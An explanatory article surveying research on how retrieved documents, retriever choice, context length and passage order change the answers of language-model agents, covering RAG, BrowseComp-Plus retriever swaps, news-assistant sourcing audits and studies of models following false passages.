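# How retrieved documents and position in a long input change what AI agents do

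## What does an agent have in front of it when it acts?

A language model agent is a program that carries out a task by repeatedly calling a large language model and executing the actions the model requests, such as searching the web, opening a file or running a command. The model takes in text and produces text, and its weights, the numbers set in training, stay the same between calls. Apart from some randomness in how the model picks its words, an agent acts differently at two steps of a task because the model receives different text. Researchers have measured, mostly since 2023, how answers and actions change depending on which documents that text contains, where a fact appears in it, and how long it is.

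### Tokens, the context and the weights

A model reads text as tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. In English, 1,000 tokens hold roughly 750 words. The context is the sequence of tokens that the model receives for one response, and the context window is the maximum length of that sequence. *Context Compaction Theory* (Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) treats the window as a hard architectural limit, meaning that the model cannot process a longer input in a single call. It gives the window of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 as 1,000,000 tokens. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested four open models with windows of about 200,000 to 256,000 tokens.

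A model can name the capital of France without an attached document because the answer is in its weights, which store what is called parametric knowledge. But the weights contain nothing useful for explaining why a company's private code has been failing since this morning. Tirmazi and colleagues point out that an agent's task usually depends on information the weights lack, such as the current code, the files the agent has edited, and the output of its tools. If this information isn't in the context, the model has no other way to get it. The weights and the context can also overlap or disagree, for instance when a document names a newer office-holder than the training data did.

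Attention connects one part of the context with another. At each layer, the model computes weights for every token over that token and the ones before it. Unlike the trained weights, these are computed afresh for each input. They are positive and add up to one, so a larger share for some tokens leaves a smaller share for the rest. The token takes in information from those positions in proportion to their weights, and the model predicts the next token from the result. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* describes every token as able to attend to every other, which makes n² pairs for n tokens. In models that write from left to right, a token can't attend to later tokens, so the count is about half of that, but it still grows with the square of the length.

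### The loop

The model keeps nothing between calls. *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents* (2026), a study of a research prototype named Ark, explains that the agent must therefore rebuild and resend whatever the model needs before each request. The software that does this is called the harness. It runs the loop, executes the tools and decides what goes into the context.

Tirmazi and colleagues describe the loop in Codex, OpenAI's open-source coding agent, and report that Claude Code, Gemini CLI and most other popular agents share the same core. The harness starts with a system prompt (a fixed block of instructions) and a list of tools with their names and parameters. It adds the user's message and sends everything to the model. If the model's response contains a tool call, the harness appends the response, runs the call, appends the result and sends the whole text, now longer,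 back to the model. If it doesn't, the harness shows the response to the user and waits. Xia and colleagues write the trajectory, the full record of a run, as a series of triples, each made up of reasoning, a tool call and an observation.

SWE-rebench (2026), a benchmark that tests coding agents on recent problem reports from public software projects, used to include a worked demonstration in its instructions to the model. In the demonstration, a user supplies a script that should print the first ten prime numbers and asks for a repair. The model writes that it will reproduce the fault, creates a file and pastes in the script. It runs the script, and the output wrongly includes 4, 6, 8 and 9. The model then corrects one line, runs the script again and submits. Each tool reply goes into the context, and the harness adds a listing of the file after each edit. By the end, the context holds four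 copies of the script: one in the user's request, one in the model's own edit and two in the listings. Only the second listing has the correction. The benchmark's team dropped the demonstration in early 2026 because newer models no longer needed it, which shortened every context without changing the tasks.

Harnesses differ in how much of the history they send to the model. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, used one that carried the full history forward unchanged. *TurnCost* (2026), an analysis of 600 published coding trajectories, assumes that each request leaves out the model's earlier reasoning. Ark sends a summary of the run so far and only the most recent interactions. Many deployed agents append until the window is nearly full, then replace the older history with a shorter summary, a step called compaction. Two agents with the same model and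 task can therefore have quite different text in front of them at step fifty.

### How eight million tokens fit through a window of 128,000

Contexts grow quickly. For an agent that itemises business expenses, *Less Context, Better Agents* (2026) reports 500 to 3,000 tokens for a single tool result and 50,000 to more than 150,000 for the full history after 15 to 30 tool interactions. (The ranges do not quite fit together. Thirty results of 3,000 tokens make 90,000, so the upper figure must include a good deal of other text, or some larger results.)

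*Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a much larger figure for Qwen3-Coder-Next, an open coding model, which used an average of 8 million tokens and 154 turns per problem. The figure comes from SWE-rebench, which limits every model's context to 128,000 tokens. The 8 million is a total over all calls, not the size of the context. Each call sends the accumulated text again, and its tokens are counted each time.

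If the context starts at c tokens and grows by g tokens per turn, the model processes Tc + gT(T − 1)/2 tokens over T turns. With a start of 5,000 tokens, growth of 625 per turn and 154 turns, the total is 8.13 million, while the context at the last turn holds only about 100,600. The starting size and growth rate are invented to match the published total, and real runs grow unevenly, but the example shows that modest additions each turn are enough to reach that total. The total rises with the square of the number of turns. Bai and colleagues describe "exponential growth" of input tokens, which overstates the growth when the history gains a steady amount each turn.

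SWE-rebench also reports that 98.5% of the model's tokens came from a cache. Providers store the computation for text they have already processed and charge less when the next request begins with the same text. The remaining 1.5% is about 122,000 tokens per problem, or roughly one full context window. In the search agents of Li and colleagues, only 5–8% of the input tokens were new to the model when it received them. Caching lowers the cost but doesn't change the context, and *FlowPlan* (2026) notes that it does not reduce the number of tokens processed. Earlier mistakes remain in the context, where every new token can still attend to them.

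Qwen3-Coder-Next is an extreme case. The other models in the table used between 0.7 and 4.8 million tokens per problem, and Claude Opus 4.6 used 1.3 million. But across eight models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, Bai and colleagues found that agentic coding used about 1,200 times as many tokens as a multi-turn chat about code, and that input drove the cost, even with caching.

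### Who supplies the text

Most of what an agent reads does not come from the person who gave it the task. The table lists who wrote each part of the context separately from who allowed it in, since these are often different parties.

| Part of the context | Who writes it | Who or what lets it in |
|---|---|---|
| System instructions | The agent's developer | The harness, in every call |
| Tool list | The developer, the user or a third party | The harness, in every call |
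| User requests | The user | The user |
| Standing project instructions | The user or the project's team | The harness, usually at the start |
| Retrieved documents | Anyone whose text is in the collection | The retriever, which ranks them, and the harness, which sets how many to include |
| Tool results | Programs, and the authors of the files and web pages that the tools open | The model, by calling the tool, and the harness, which may shorten the result |
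| Earlier reasoning and tool calls | The model | The harness |
| The agent's own notes | The model | The model, by reading them back, or the harness |
| Summaries of older history | Usually the model, at the harness's prompting | The harness |

A retriever searches a collection of documents and ranks what it finds. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) places those results in the context before the model answers. Standing instructions are often kept in a project file. Claude Code, for example, loads files named CLAUDE.md into the context at the start and leaves the model to find other files with search tools. Notes are text that the agent saves outside the context window and reads again later, such as a to-do list. Anthropic recommends them for tasks too long for a single window.

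In *SWE-Pruner* (2026), operations that read files accounted for 76.1% of the tokens used by a simple coding agent with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on SWE-bench Verified. The agent's tool calls retrieved text that people had written, mostly without the task in mind. The text a web search agent retrieves may come from complete strangers. The harness marks which parts are instructions and which are tool results, but the model receives everything as one sequence of tokens.

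An agent's information environment is all the text that reaches its context during a task, whoever wrote it and however it got there. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) asserts that the contents of the model's context window are the main determinant of the quality of every response. This is a plausible engineering judgement. Finding out how much the information environment matters, and which of its features matter, requires changing one feature at a time.

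### What an experimenter can change

An agent might have to decide whether a customer may return an opened laptop, when one paragraph of a company handbook answers the question. An experimenter can keep the task and the model the same and change whether the context includes that paragraph, where it appears among the same twenty paragraphs, or how many paragraphs the context contains (two hundred instead of twenty).

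The effects of a paragraph's presence, its position and the length of the context are hard to separate. Deleting the paragraph also shortens the context, so a careful experimenter replaces it with another of equal length. Length and position are even harder to separate, because no design can lengthen the context and keep both the paragraph's absolute and relative position fixed. Suppose the paragraph begins at token 5,000 of 10,000. If the experimenter adds 90,000 tokens after it, it still begins at token 5,000 but is now near the start of the context, and far from the question if the question comes last. If the experimenter instead splits the new text evenly before and after it, the paragraph stays in the middle but moves to token 50,000. The choice of added text also matters, because two hundred paragraphs about returns make a different test from two hundred about office furniture.

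Each tool result an agent receives adds new information, lengthens the context and pushes the user's request further from the end, all at once. Xia and colleagues observe that most research on long contexts has used a single long input, whereas an agent's context builds up over many turns and from many sources. Contexts also soon differ between runs that start from identical conditions. When Bai and colleagues ran the same agent four times on the same problem, the run that used the most tokens used, on average, about twice as many as the run that used the fewest. Because of this variation, results from single runs deserve some suspicion, and SWE-rebench runs every model five times with the same harness and prompts.

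### Gold documents, distractors and exact match

Controlled experiments mostly use questions with short, known answers, such as "In what year did Marie Curie win her second Nobel Prize?" (1911). The gold document is the one that contains the answer, here a passage about her chemistry prize. A distractor looks relevant but does not contain the answer. An example is a passage about her physics prize, which mentions the same person and award and includes a year, 1903, that could be mistaken for the answer. Unrelated text, such as a passage about tidal power, makes an easier test. An experimenter can combine the gold document with distractors to build contexts of any length and put the answer at any point in them.

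Most models can answer this question from their weights, so a correct answer doesn't prove that the model used the document. Experimenters can check for this by first asking the question without any documents, or they can choose facts that the training data cannot have contained.

Exact match is the simplest way to score the answers. A program compares the model's answer with a list of accepted answers, ignoring capitals, punctuation and articles. A match earns one point and anything else earns none. The method is easy to run and doesn't depend on a grader's opinion, but it rejects some correct answers. If the accepted answer is "1911", then "She won it in 1911" fails. A looser version gives the point if the accepted answer appears anywhere in the output, but it also accepts "either 1903 or 1911". A change in the context that only makes a model wordier can therefore lower its score under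 the strict rule and leave it unchanged under the loose one.

Longer answers need a different grading method. Coding benchmarks run tests on the agent's final code. For search agents, Xia and colleagues gave another language model the question, the correct answer, the agent's answer and its last piece of reasoning. The model then classified how the run had ended, with the majority of five votes deciding the label. Human experts also labelled 300 trajectories, and their labels matched the model's in 98.7% of cases.

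## How does retrieval change what a model says?

A retriever selects the few passages, out of thousands or billions, that a model receives when it answers a question. Replacing the retriever can therefore change the answer even if the question and the model stay the same.

### From a collection of documents to an answer

Before anyone asks a question, a program splits the documents into chunks, since a chunk about one subject is easier to match with a question than a long document about many. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) coined the term RAG in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. They split each article in a December 2018 copy of Wikipedia into separate 100-word chunks, which gave 21 million chunks. Cuts like these ignore where sentences and topics end, so a chunk can begin with "She won it again in 1911" when the woman's name is in the previous chunk.

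The program then builds an index, which works either by matching words or by comparing meanings. The standard word-matching method is BM25, which adds up a score for each word t of the query:

score = Σ rarity(t) × f(k₁ + 1) / (f + k₁(1 − b + bL))

Here f is the number of times the word occurs in the document, L is the document's length divided by the average length, and the rarity term is larger for words that few documents contain. k₁ controls how quickly repeated occurrences add less to the score. In a document of average length, ten occurrences of a word count 1.7 times as much as one when k₁ is 0.9, and 7.4 times as much when k₁ is 25. b controls how strongly the formula penalizes long documents. BM25 is fast and exact, but a search for "opened laptop" will miss a passage that only mentions "unsealed computers".

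An embedding index can find that passage. An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network computes from a text, and training makes the lists similar for texts with related meanings. Lewis and colleagues used one network for passages and another for questions. They measured similarity by the inner product, which multiplies the corresponding entries of the two lists and adds up the results. Embedding search has roughly the opposite weakness to BM25. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Semantic Similarity* that a ready-made retriever of either kind makes it hard to require an exact phrase or combine several weak clues.

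When a question arrives, the retriever scores the chunks against it and ranks them. Some systems add a reranker, a slower model that reads the question together with each of the top chunks and reorders them. The harness then inserts the top k chunks into the context, where k is often 5 or 10, and the model writes its answer. If k is 10, a relevant chunk ranked eleventh can't affect the answer because the model never sees it.

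### The sum over documents

Lewis and colleagues gave the process a formula. In its simpler version, the probability of an answer is a sum over the top k retrieved documents z:

p(answer | question) ≈ Σ p(z | question) × p(answer | question, z)

The first factor is the weight the retriever gives the document, which rises with the inner product. The second is the probability the answering model assigns to the whole answer, given the question and that one document.

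Suppose a customer asks whether she may return an opened laptop, and the retriever finds two documents. The current returns policy has weight 0.7, and the model answers "yes, within 14 days" with probability 0.9 when it reads that policy. An old forum post has weight 0.3, and the model gives the same answer with probability 0.1 when it reads the post. The overall probability of that answer is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66. Changing only the retriever can make the answer unlikely. If another retriever swaps the weights, the probability falls to 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.34, and if it finds only the forum post, the probability is 0.1.

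The sum also makes it possible to train the question encoder and the answering model together, without labels showing which document is right for each training question. Training adjusted both to make the correct answers more probable, which rewards the retriever for giving weight to useful documents.

This system, whose answering model has 400 million parameters, scored 44.5% exact match on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions. T5-11B, a far larger model that answered from its weights alone, scored 34.5%. The models differ in more than retrieval, so the ten-point gap doesn't isolate the effect of retrieval. The system also still drew on its weights, answering correctly 11.8% of the time when no retrieved document contained the answer.

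A second version of the formula takes the sum separately for each token, so different documents can supply different words. In an output about a novelist, one document had most of the weight as the model began the title *The Sun Also Rises*, and another did as it began *A Farewell to Arms*. After the first token of each title, the weights evened out. The team then gave the same answering model the words "The Sun" without any documents, and it completed the title, so the model can use a document to start a phrase and finish it from what is stored in its own parameters.

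The order of documents doesn't affect a sum, so a document's rank matters here only through its weight. Later systems stopped using this sum. *A Systematic Review of Key Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG) Systems* (2025) describes an early successor, Fusion-in-Decoder, that let the model attend to several passages at once. Current systems usually join the passages into one text. The model can then combine a date from one passage with a name from another, which it can't do if it reads each alone. But each passage now has a position, so reordering the passages changes the input.

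### When the agent writes the queries

The basic pipeline searches once, using the user's question as the query. A search agent writes its own queries, reads the results and searches again. *Rethinking Agentic Search with Pi-Serini* (Hsu, Yang and Lin, 2026) describes a small search agent with three tools. The first runs a BM25 search, stores up to 1,000 ranked documents outside the context and shows the model excerpts from the top five. The second shows more of the stored ranking, and the third opens a document a portion at a time. After 210 seconds the harness blocks the tools and prompts the model to answer, and at 300 seconds it ends the run.

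The model now helps select which retrieved documents it reads. On BrowseComp-Plus, a benchmark of 830 hard search questions, searches by an agent using GPT-5.5 returned 94.7% of the documents needed as evidence. Excerpts from 73.6% of the needed documents appeared in the context, and the model opened or cited 58.9%. Evidence that was returned but never appeared in the context stayed in the stored rankings and could not affect the answer.

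Early results also shape later queries. Hsu and colleagues compared runs in which GPT-5.5 succeeded and Claude Opus 4.7 failed. Both models sometimes guessed a candidate and searched for it. When the candidate didn't fit, GPT-5.5 tended to return to the original clues, whereas Claude Opus 4.7 often kept searching for more about the same wrong candidate. These are selected cases, so they don't establish how common the habit is, but they show how one misleading result can influence many later searches.

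### Changing the retriever and keeping the agent

Experiments on the live web can't isolate the retriever's effect, because pages and rankings change from week to week and commercial search engines' ranking methods aren't public. *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) replaces the web with a fixed collection of 100,195 documents. It starts from BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions whose answers are short and easy to check but hard to find. OpenAI's o3 model looked for web pages that supported each answer, and 14 student annotators spent more than 400 hours checking them. The team kept 830 questions and added pages from related web searches as distractors. Each question has an average of 6.1 evidence documents, of which 2.9 are "gold", meaning they contain the answer.

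The team gave each model the same instructions and one search tool, which returned the first 512 tokens of the top five documents. They changed only the retriever behind the tool, from BM25 to Qwen3-Embedding-8B, an open embedding model. GPT-4.1 graded the answers. The table shows some of the results.

| Model | Correct with BM25 | Correct with Qwen3-Embedding-8B | Searches per question, BM25 → embedding |
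|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 55.9% | 70.1% | 23.2 → 21.7 |
| o3 | 49.3% | 63.5% | 25.9 → 24.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B, high effort | 28.7% | 42.9% | 19.5 → 18.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19.0% | 28.7% | 7.4 → 6.0 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 15.5% | 36.1% | 11.2 → 10.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 14.6% | 35.4% | 10.4 → 8.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 3.5% | 10.4% | 0.9 → 0.9 |

Every model tested did better with the embedding retriever. GPT-5 gained 14 points on 830 questions, about six times the standard error, so the choice of questions doesn't explain the gain. The gain also includes the effects of whatever the agent did differently in response to the new documents, since the model writes different queries once its first search returns different results.

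Searching repeatedly also made up for much of BM25's weakness. With the full question as a single query, BM25's top five results contained only 1.2% of the evidence documents, compared with 14.5% for the embedding retriever. GPT-5 with BM25 found 61.7% of them over its 23 searches.

Chen and colleagues also gave GPT-4.1 all the evidence documents for each question, without retrieval. It answered 93.5% of the questions correctly, compared with 35.4% when it searched with the better retriever. Most of its failures with the retriever therefore came before the final step of answering from the evidence. With the same search tool, even a perfect retriever would not have closed the whole gap, because the supplied evidence had no distractors and the tool cut each document to 512 tokens. For 13.5% of the questions, no gold document still contained the answer after the cut. Adding a tool that opened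 full documents raised GPT-4.1's score to 43.6%.

### How much of the gap was BM25's settings?

Hsu and colleagues found that much of the advantage of embeddings over word matching in the table came from poor settings for word matching. The default values, k₁ = 0.9 and b = 0.4, suit short passages, but documents in BrowseComp-Plus average more than 5,000 words. They changed the values to k₁ = 25 and b = 1 and kept GPT-5.4, the tools and the time limit the same. On 100 questions, accuracy rose from 64% to 82%, and the share of evidence found rose from 84.6% to 95.7%. This comparison is as well controlled as the first retriever swap, since only two numbers changed. But the team chose the values using questions from the same benchmark, so the gain on a new collection might well be smaller.

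Hsu and colleagues' agent with GPT-5 and tuned BM25 scored 74.6% on the full benchmark, slightly above the 73.0% they report for GPT-5 with embeddings in the earlier experiment. The two setups used different harnesses as well as different retrievers. The table gives 70.1% for the same embedding runs, which Hsu and colleagues regraded with a different model to get 73.0%. Differences of two or three points between papers on this benchmark may therefore be due only to the choice of grading model.

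*Beyond Semantic Similarity* includes a smaller test of swapping the retriever, with a newer model. GPT-5.4 nano answered 32 of 100 questions correctly with BM25 and 45 with Qwen3-Embedding-8B. The difference is only about twice the standard error if the runs are independent, so it would be weak evidence by itself, but it is in the same direction as the difference in the larger test.

The paper mainly proposes replacing the retriever with terminal commands that the agent uses to search the raw files, such as grep, which finds every line containing a given string. With these commands, GPT-5.4 nano answered 73 of the 100 questions, even though its searches found only 28.0% of the gold documents on average, compared with 56.7% for the embedding retriever. Li and colleagues attribute the gain to how closely the agent could inspect a document once it had found one. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 on all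 830 questions, terminal search raised accuracy from 69% to 80%. The terminal agent correctly answered 176 questions that the agent with the embedding retriever missed, and for 59 of those the retriever had returned every gold document. The terminal agents also ran in different harnesses, so part of the gain may come from the software around them.

### Larger collections, and what models know without searching

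Terminal search did badly when the collection grew beyond 100,000 documents, which is still a small collection. On a sample of 100 questions, doubling the collection to 200,000 documents lowered the agent's accuracy by 13.6 points and more than doubled its tool calls. At 400,000 documents, accuracy was 37.5%.

Chen and colleagues enlarged their collection to 9.77 million documents and found the same ranking of retrievers. (They call this roughly ten times the original size, but it is nearly a hundred times.) They tested answers on the larger collection with only two models, both weak, and the gap between the retrievers narrowed. For Qwen3-32B, the advantage of embeddings fell from 6.9 points to 1.7. The direction of the effect seems likely to hold on larger collections, but its size is much less certain.

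In *CMASS*, Sharifymoghaddam, Gu and colleagues (2026) matched questions from BrowseComp-Plus and three other benchmarks to a collection of 553 million documents that NVIDIA had assembled for training language models. They kept a question only if the collection supported every fact in it, and reworded some questions to achieve this. All their agents searched with BM25. The study compares answers given without search, with search, and from documents placed directly in the context.

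On 80 questions from BrowseComp-Plus, search raised GPT-6.1 Sol's accuracy from 52.5% to 85.0%, and that of the small open model Qwen 3.5 9B from 5.0% to 16.3%. On 204 questions from HotpotQA, which require linking facts from different Wikipedia articles, the smaller model gained more. Qwen 3.5 9B rose from 27.5% to 70.1%, while GPT-6.1 Sol rose only from 89.7% to 94.6% because it could already answer most of the questions without search. How much retrieval helps depends on what the model already knows and how well it searches. A small model gains much more when the search is easy than when it is hard.

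*Superintelligent Retrieval Agent* (2026) warns that BrowseComp's questions and answers have spread through papers, leaderboards and logs, from which they can reach training data. Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues can't tell whether GPT-6.1 Sol scored 52.5% without any search because it had memorised answers or because it worked them out from general knowledge. Either way, a model that can answer a question without search will give the same answer with a good retriever or a bad one, so the same retriever swap would show a smaller effect than it should. Testing without documents matters more in newer experiments than it did in the 2025 ones.

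GPT-6.1 Sol missed 34 of the 423 questions when it searched. Given the supporting documents directly, it answered 32 of those 34 (94%) correctly. This agrees with GPT-4.1's 93.5% a year earlier, but it is a weaker test. The team reran only the questions the model had missed and ran each condition once, and some of the wrong answers would have been corrected on a second attempt even if the model had searched again. The first run may also have retrieved the evidence for some questions, with the model then reasoning badly from it.

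Finding more of the evidence doesn't guarantee a better answer. On questions from Total Recall QA, many of which require a count or total over a complete set of items, Qwen 3.5 9B's searches covered 85.8% of the reasoning steps, compared with 79.7% for GPT-6.1 Sol. But Qwen answered 57.4% of the questions correctly, while Sol answered 94.1%. Sol could answer 86.8% without searching, which probably explains most of its lead.

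### Does a cited source support the claim?

Retrieval lets a model cite sources in its answer, but a citation doesn't prove where a claim came from. The model writes citations the same way it writes the rest of the answer, so it can take a claim from its weights and cite a retrieved document that happens to be about the same subject.

BrowseComp-Plus shows that the retriever affects citations too. Chen and colleagues asked the models to cite documents and measured what share of the cited documents annotators had marked as evidence. Switching from BM25 to the embedding retriever raised that share from 71.8% to 83.4% for GPT-5 and from 31.9% to 52.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. More accurate citations didn't always come with more correct answers. With the embedding retriever, o3 reached 91.8% but got fewer answers right than GPT-5.

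This measure checks whether a document is evidence for the question, so a document can pass even if it contains nothing about the sentence that cites it. To catch that, someone has to compare the source with the claim.

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC audited AI assistants' answers to news questions. The audit, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), covers 22 broadcasters in 18 countries and 14 languages. In May and June 2025, each broadcaster put 30 common questions, such as "Is Türkiye in the EU?", to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The prompts asked the assistants to use the broadcaster's own material where possible. Journalists then judged 2,709 answers on accuracy, sourcing, context, whether they separated opinion from fact, and whether they added opinions to what the source said.

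They found at least one significant issue in 45% of the answers, and some issue, however small, in 81%. Sourcing was the most frequent significant problem, at 31%, followed by accuracy at 20% and missing context at 14%. The 31% also includes answers with no sources and answers with source claims that nobody could verify, so it is not the rate at which citations fail to support claims.

Gemini raises the averages considerably. It had significant sourcing issues in 72% of its answers, compared with 24% for ChatGPT and 15% each for Copilot and Perplexity. Without Gemini, the average for significant sourcing issues would be about 18%, and the average for significant issues of any kind would be about 34%. In answer to a question from Radio France about Elon Musk, Gemini presented a satirical radio segment as a factual source and altered a quotation from it. The link led to a video from a different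 news organisation, The Telegraph, that contained none of the information.

The type of question also mattered. Excluding sourcing problems, journalists found significant issues in 47% of answers about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake, which kept changing, and in 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. The assistants refused to answer only 17 of 3,113 questions, counting both the common questions and the broadcasters' own additional ones.

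These figures describe products from mid-2025, and companies have replaced the models since. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) shows that the October 2025 study was still the one in use in July 2026. Markowska's *Jak sztuczna inteligencja przeinacza wiadomości* (2026) reports that a Polish research body presented a replication with similar results in January 2026. The ratings are also judgements by employees of the organisations whose material the prompts requested. That doesn't make them wrong, but another panel might set a different threshold for "significant".

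### What an audit can't show

An audit of this kind measures how often a product fails, which no experiment on a fixed collection can do, but it can't show why. Suppose an assistant gives the wrong death toll for an earthquake. The search may have returned yesterday's article, or today's article cut off before the number. The article itself may have been wrong. The model may have had the right figure in its context and misread it, or ignored the article and answered from its weights. An outside judge can't tell these causes apart, because the wrong number and the link are the same in every case.

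Comparisons between assistants have the same difficulty, because their models, retrievers and collections all differ. The Institute for Public Policy Research, a British think tank, examined which publishers assistants cited in answers about current affairs. It found that ChatGPT and Gemini never cited the BBC, while Google's AI Overviews cited it in 52.5% of answers, according to City AM's *ChatGPT sidelines BBC as AI news skews sources*. Some publishers license their articles to AI companies, and others try to block the companies' access. The BBC may therefore be missing because the retrievers couldn't access its articles, rather than because of how they ranked articles or how the models chose among them.

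Comparisons over time are also hard to interpret. Among the BBC's own answers, the share with significant issues fell from 51% in its first study, published in February 2025, to 37% in the second. Better models, better search or a change in the news could explain the drop. To separate these causes, researchers would need a record of the passages each assistant retrieved and a second run of the same question with one passage replaced.

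## What does a model do when a retrieved document is wrong or does not contain the answer?

Researchers have replaced passages in controlled experiments to study three problems: a document contradicts what the model learned in training, two documents in the context contradict each other, or the documents lack the information needed to answer the question.

Both kinds of contradiction are knowledge conflicts. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) uses the usual names for them. In a context-memory conflict, a document contradicts the knowledge stored in the model's weights, and in an inter-context conflict, one document contradicts another. The paper also lists conflicts within the weights, which appear when a model answers the same question differently after it is reworded.

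### Changing one fact by degrees

Wu, Wu and Zou (*ClashEval*, 2024) measured how wrong a document can be before a model stops relying on it. They collected 1,294 questions about drug doses, news, dates, Olympic records, names and places, each with a passage containing the answer. They first asked each question without the passage and recorded the model's answer. For models that reveal token probabilities, they also computed the model's confidence in that answer from the probabilities of its tokens. Then they changed the answer in the passage and asked again with the altered passage in the context.

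The alterations ranged from subtle to absurd. For most numerical questions, the team multiplied the true value by ten different factors between 0.1 and 10. For names, Bob Green might become Rob Greene, then Bilgorn Grevalle, then Blob Lawnface. In one example, GPT-4o without a document gave a drug's maximum dose as 20 mg, when the correct dose was 30 mg. It answered 30 mg when the passage gave 30 mg and 45 mg when the passage gave 45 mg, but it went back to 20 mg when the passage gave 300 mg.

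When GPT-4o's own answer was right and the document was wrong, it adopted the document's answer 60.8% of the time and kept its own 32.7% of the time. The 2024 version of Claude Opus adopted the wrong answer only 31.3% of the time. When the document was right and the model's own answer was wrong, GPT-4o followed the document 90.3% of the time and Claude Opus 90.1%. Claude Opus rejected far more errors while accepting corrections about as often, so a model can, to some extent, tell wrong documents from correct ones.

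The further the altered value was from the model's own answer, the less often the model adopted it. When the model's confidence was 10 percentage points higher, it preferred the document 1 to 4.5 percentage points less often, depending on the subject.

The 60.8% figure is how often models adopted a wrong document when given one. It doesn't show how often real systems go wrong, because the team supplied far more wrong documents than a normal search would. The team also told the models, in the standard prompt, to use the retrieved context. GPT-4o wrote the questions, and some are flawed. One example in the paper gives the Olympic record for 10,000 metres of speed skating as 49.45 seconds, which would require a speed of about 200 metres per second.

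### Real documents that correct the model

In *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents*, Kortukov, Rubinstein and colleagues (2024) objected that planting errors in documents reverses retrieval's usual purpose of correcting a model. They selected questions that a model answered wrongly from its weights, then gave it a real passage containing the right answer. Across six sets of questions, three open models kept their wrong answer in 0.1% to 6.2% of cases.

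Llama 2 7B changed to the correct answer in 77.0% of cases on average, but in 21.3% it changed to a different wrong answer. The prompt asked for an answer taken directly from the context, which discourages a model from relying on knowledge stored in its weights.

In the few cases where the model kept its wrong answer despite the passage, that answer also appeared in the passage. For example, when asked about the main performer at a Super Bowl halftime show, the model answered "Beyoncé" both without the passage and with it, although the passage named Coldplay as the headliner and Beyoncé as a guest. Kortukov and colleagues use the term "parametric bias" for this tendency to keep a wrong answer from the weights when the same words appear in the document. To test this explanation, they added the model's wrong answer after the passage, under the label "Unrelated text". On one set of questions,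 the share of wrong answers that Llama 2 7B kept rose from 0.4% to 12.0%.

The two studies are more consistent with each other than their framing suggests. Models from 2023 and 2024 mostly followed the document, which improved their answers when the document was right and made them worse when it was wrong.

### Newer models still follow a false document

*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) tested more recent models on 450 questions, mostly about films, books and other creative works. Each prompt consisted of one false sentence, such as one naming the wrong director of a film, followed by the question. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the false answer 99.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 98.4% of the time, and the rates were almost as high for famous works. Because the prompt contained nothing else, a model could reasonably take the false sentence as a premise, so these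 figures probably overstate how easily false text misleads the models.

The rest of the experiment supports that reading. When the models answered the question first and then saw the false sentence in the next turn, presented as a new source that disagreed, both followed it about 85% of the time, and just over 70% of the time for the most famous works. When the prompt told the model to use its own knowledge and warned that the document might contain errors, the rate fell to 7.6% for Claude and 6.1% for GPT-5.5. The same instruction worked much less well on two open models, with Llama 4 Maverick following the false sentence 50.6% of the time and DeepSeek V3 70.8%.

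*FutureBench* (Lai and Huang, 2026) used a more natural prompt, which let the model use both the passage and its own knowledge and give whichever answer it believed. Another model wrote a true and a false news-style passage for each of 3,629 questions about dated events. Some events happened before the tested models' knowledge cutoff, the date their training data ends, and others happened after.

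| Model | Adopts false passage, event before cutoff | Adopts false passage, event after cutoff | Correct with true passage, event before cutoff | Correct with true passage, event after cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 33.9% | 80.5% | 85.8% | 86.2% |
| GPT-5.1 | 42.7% | 92.0% | 92.3% | 86.9% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 79.9% | 93.4% | 77.4% | 82.7% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 80.8% | 88.8% | 82.9% | 82.0% |
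| GPT-4.1 mini | 82.1% | 94.1% | 84.2% | 86.6% |

GPT-5.1 and o4-mini rejected most false answers in passages about events that their training data could have covered. They adopted most false answers about later events, because they had learned little in training that could contradict the passage. Without a passage, they answered at most 10% of the questions about those later events correctly.

Telling a model to check a retrieved passage can make it more likely to adopt a false answer. Lai and Huang told models to assess the passage's reliability and then either answer from it or abstain. On events before the cutoff, adoption of false answers rose from 42.7% to 74.8% for GPT-5.1 and from 33.9% to 87.0% for o4-mini. For example, when asked whom Joe Biden nominated as health secretary in December 2020 and given a false passage naming Julián Castro, o4-mini answered correctly with the ordinary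 prompt but answered Castro with the checking prompt. The checking prompt also tells the model to prioritize the passage over its own knowledge, and a fluent false passage contains little to show that it is false. With true passages, the checking prompt reduced GPT-5.1's accuracy from 92.3% to 62.5%, almost entirely because the model abstained.

### When two documents disagree

Retrieval usually returns several documents, so a false one may appear alongside a true one. *MisleadQA* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) tested six open models of 8 to 32 billion parameters on 959 multiple-choice questions, counting only those each model could answer without help. A false passage alone led the models to the wrong answer in 75.4% of cases. When a correct passage accompanied it, the rate fell to 21.0%. That rate depended heavily on the order of the passages. It was 38.1% when the false passage came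 first and 3.9% when the correct passage came first.

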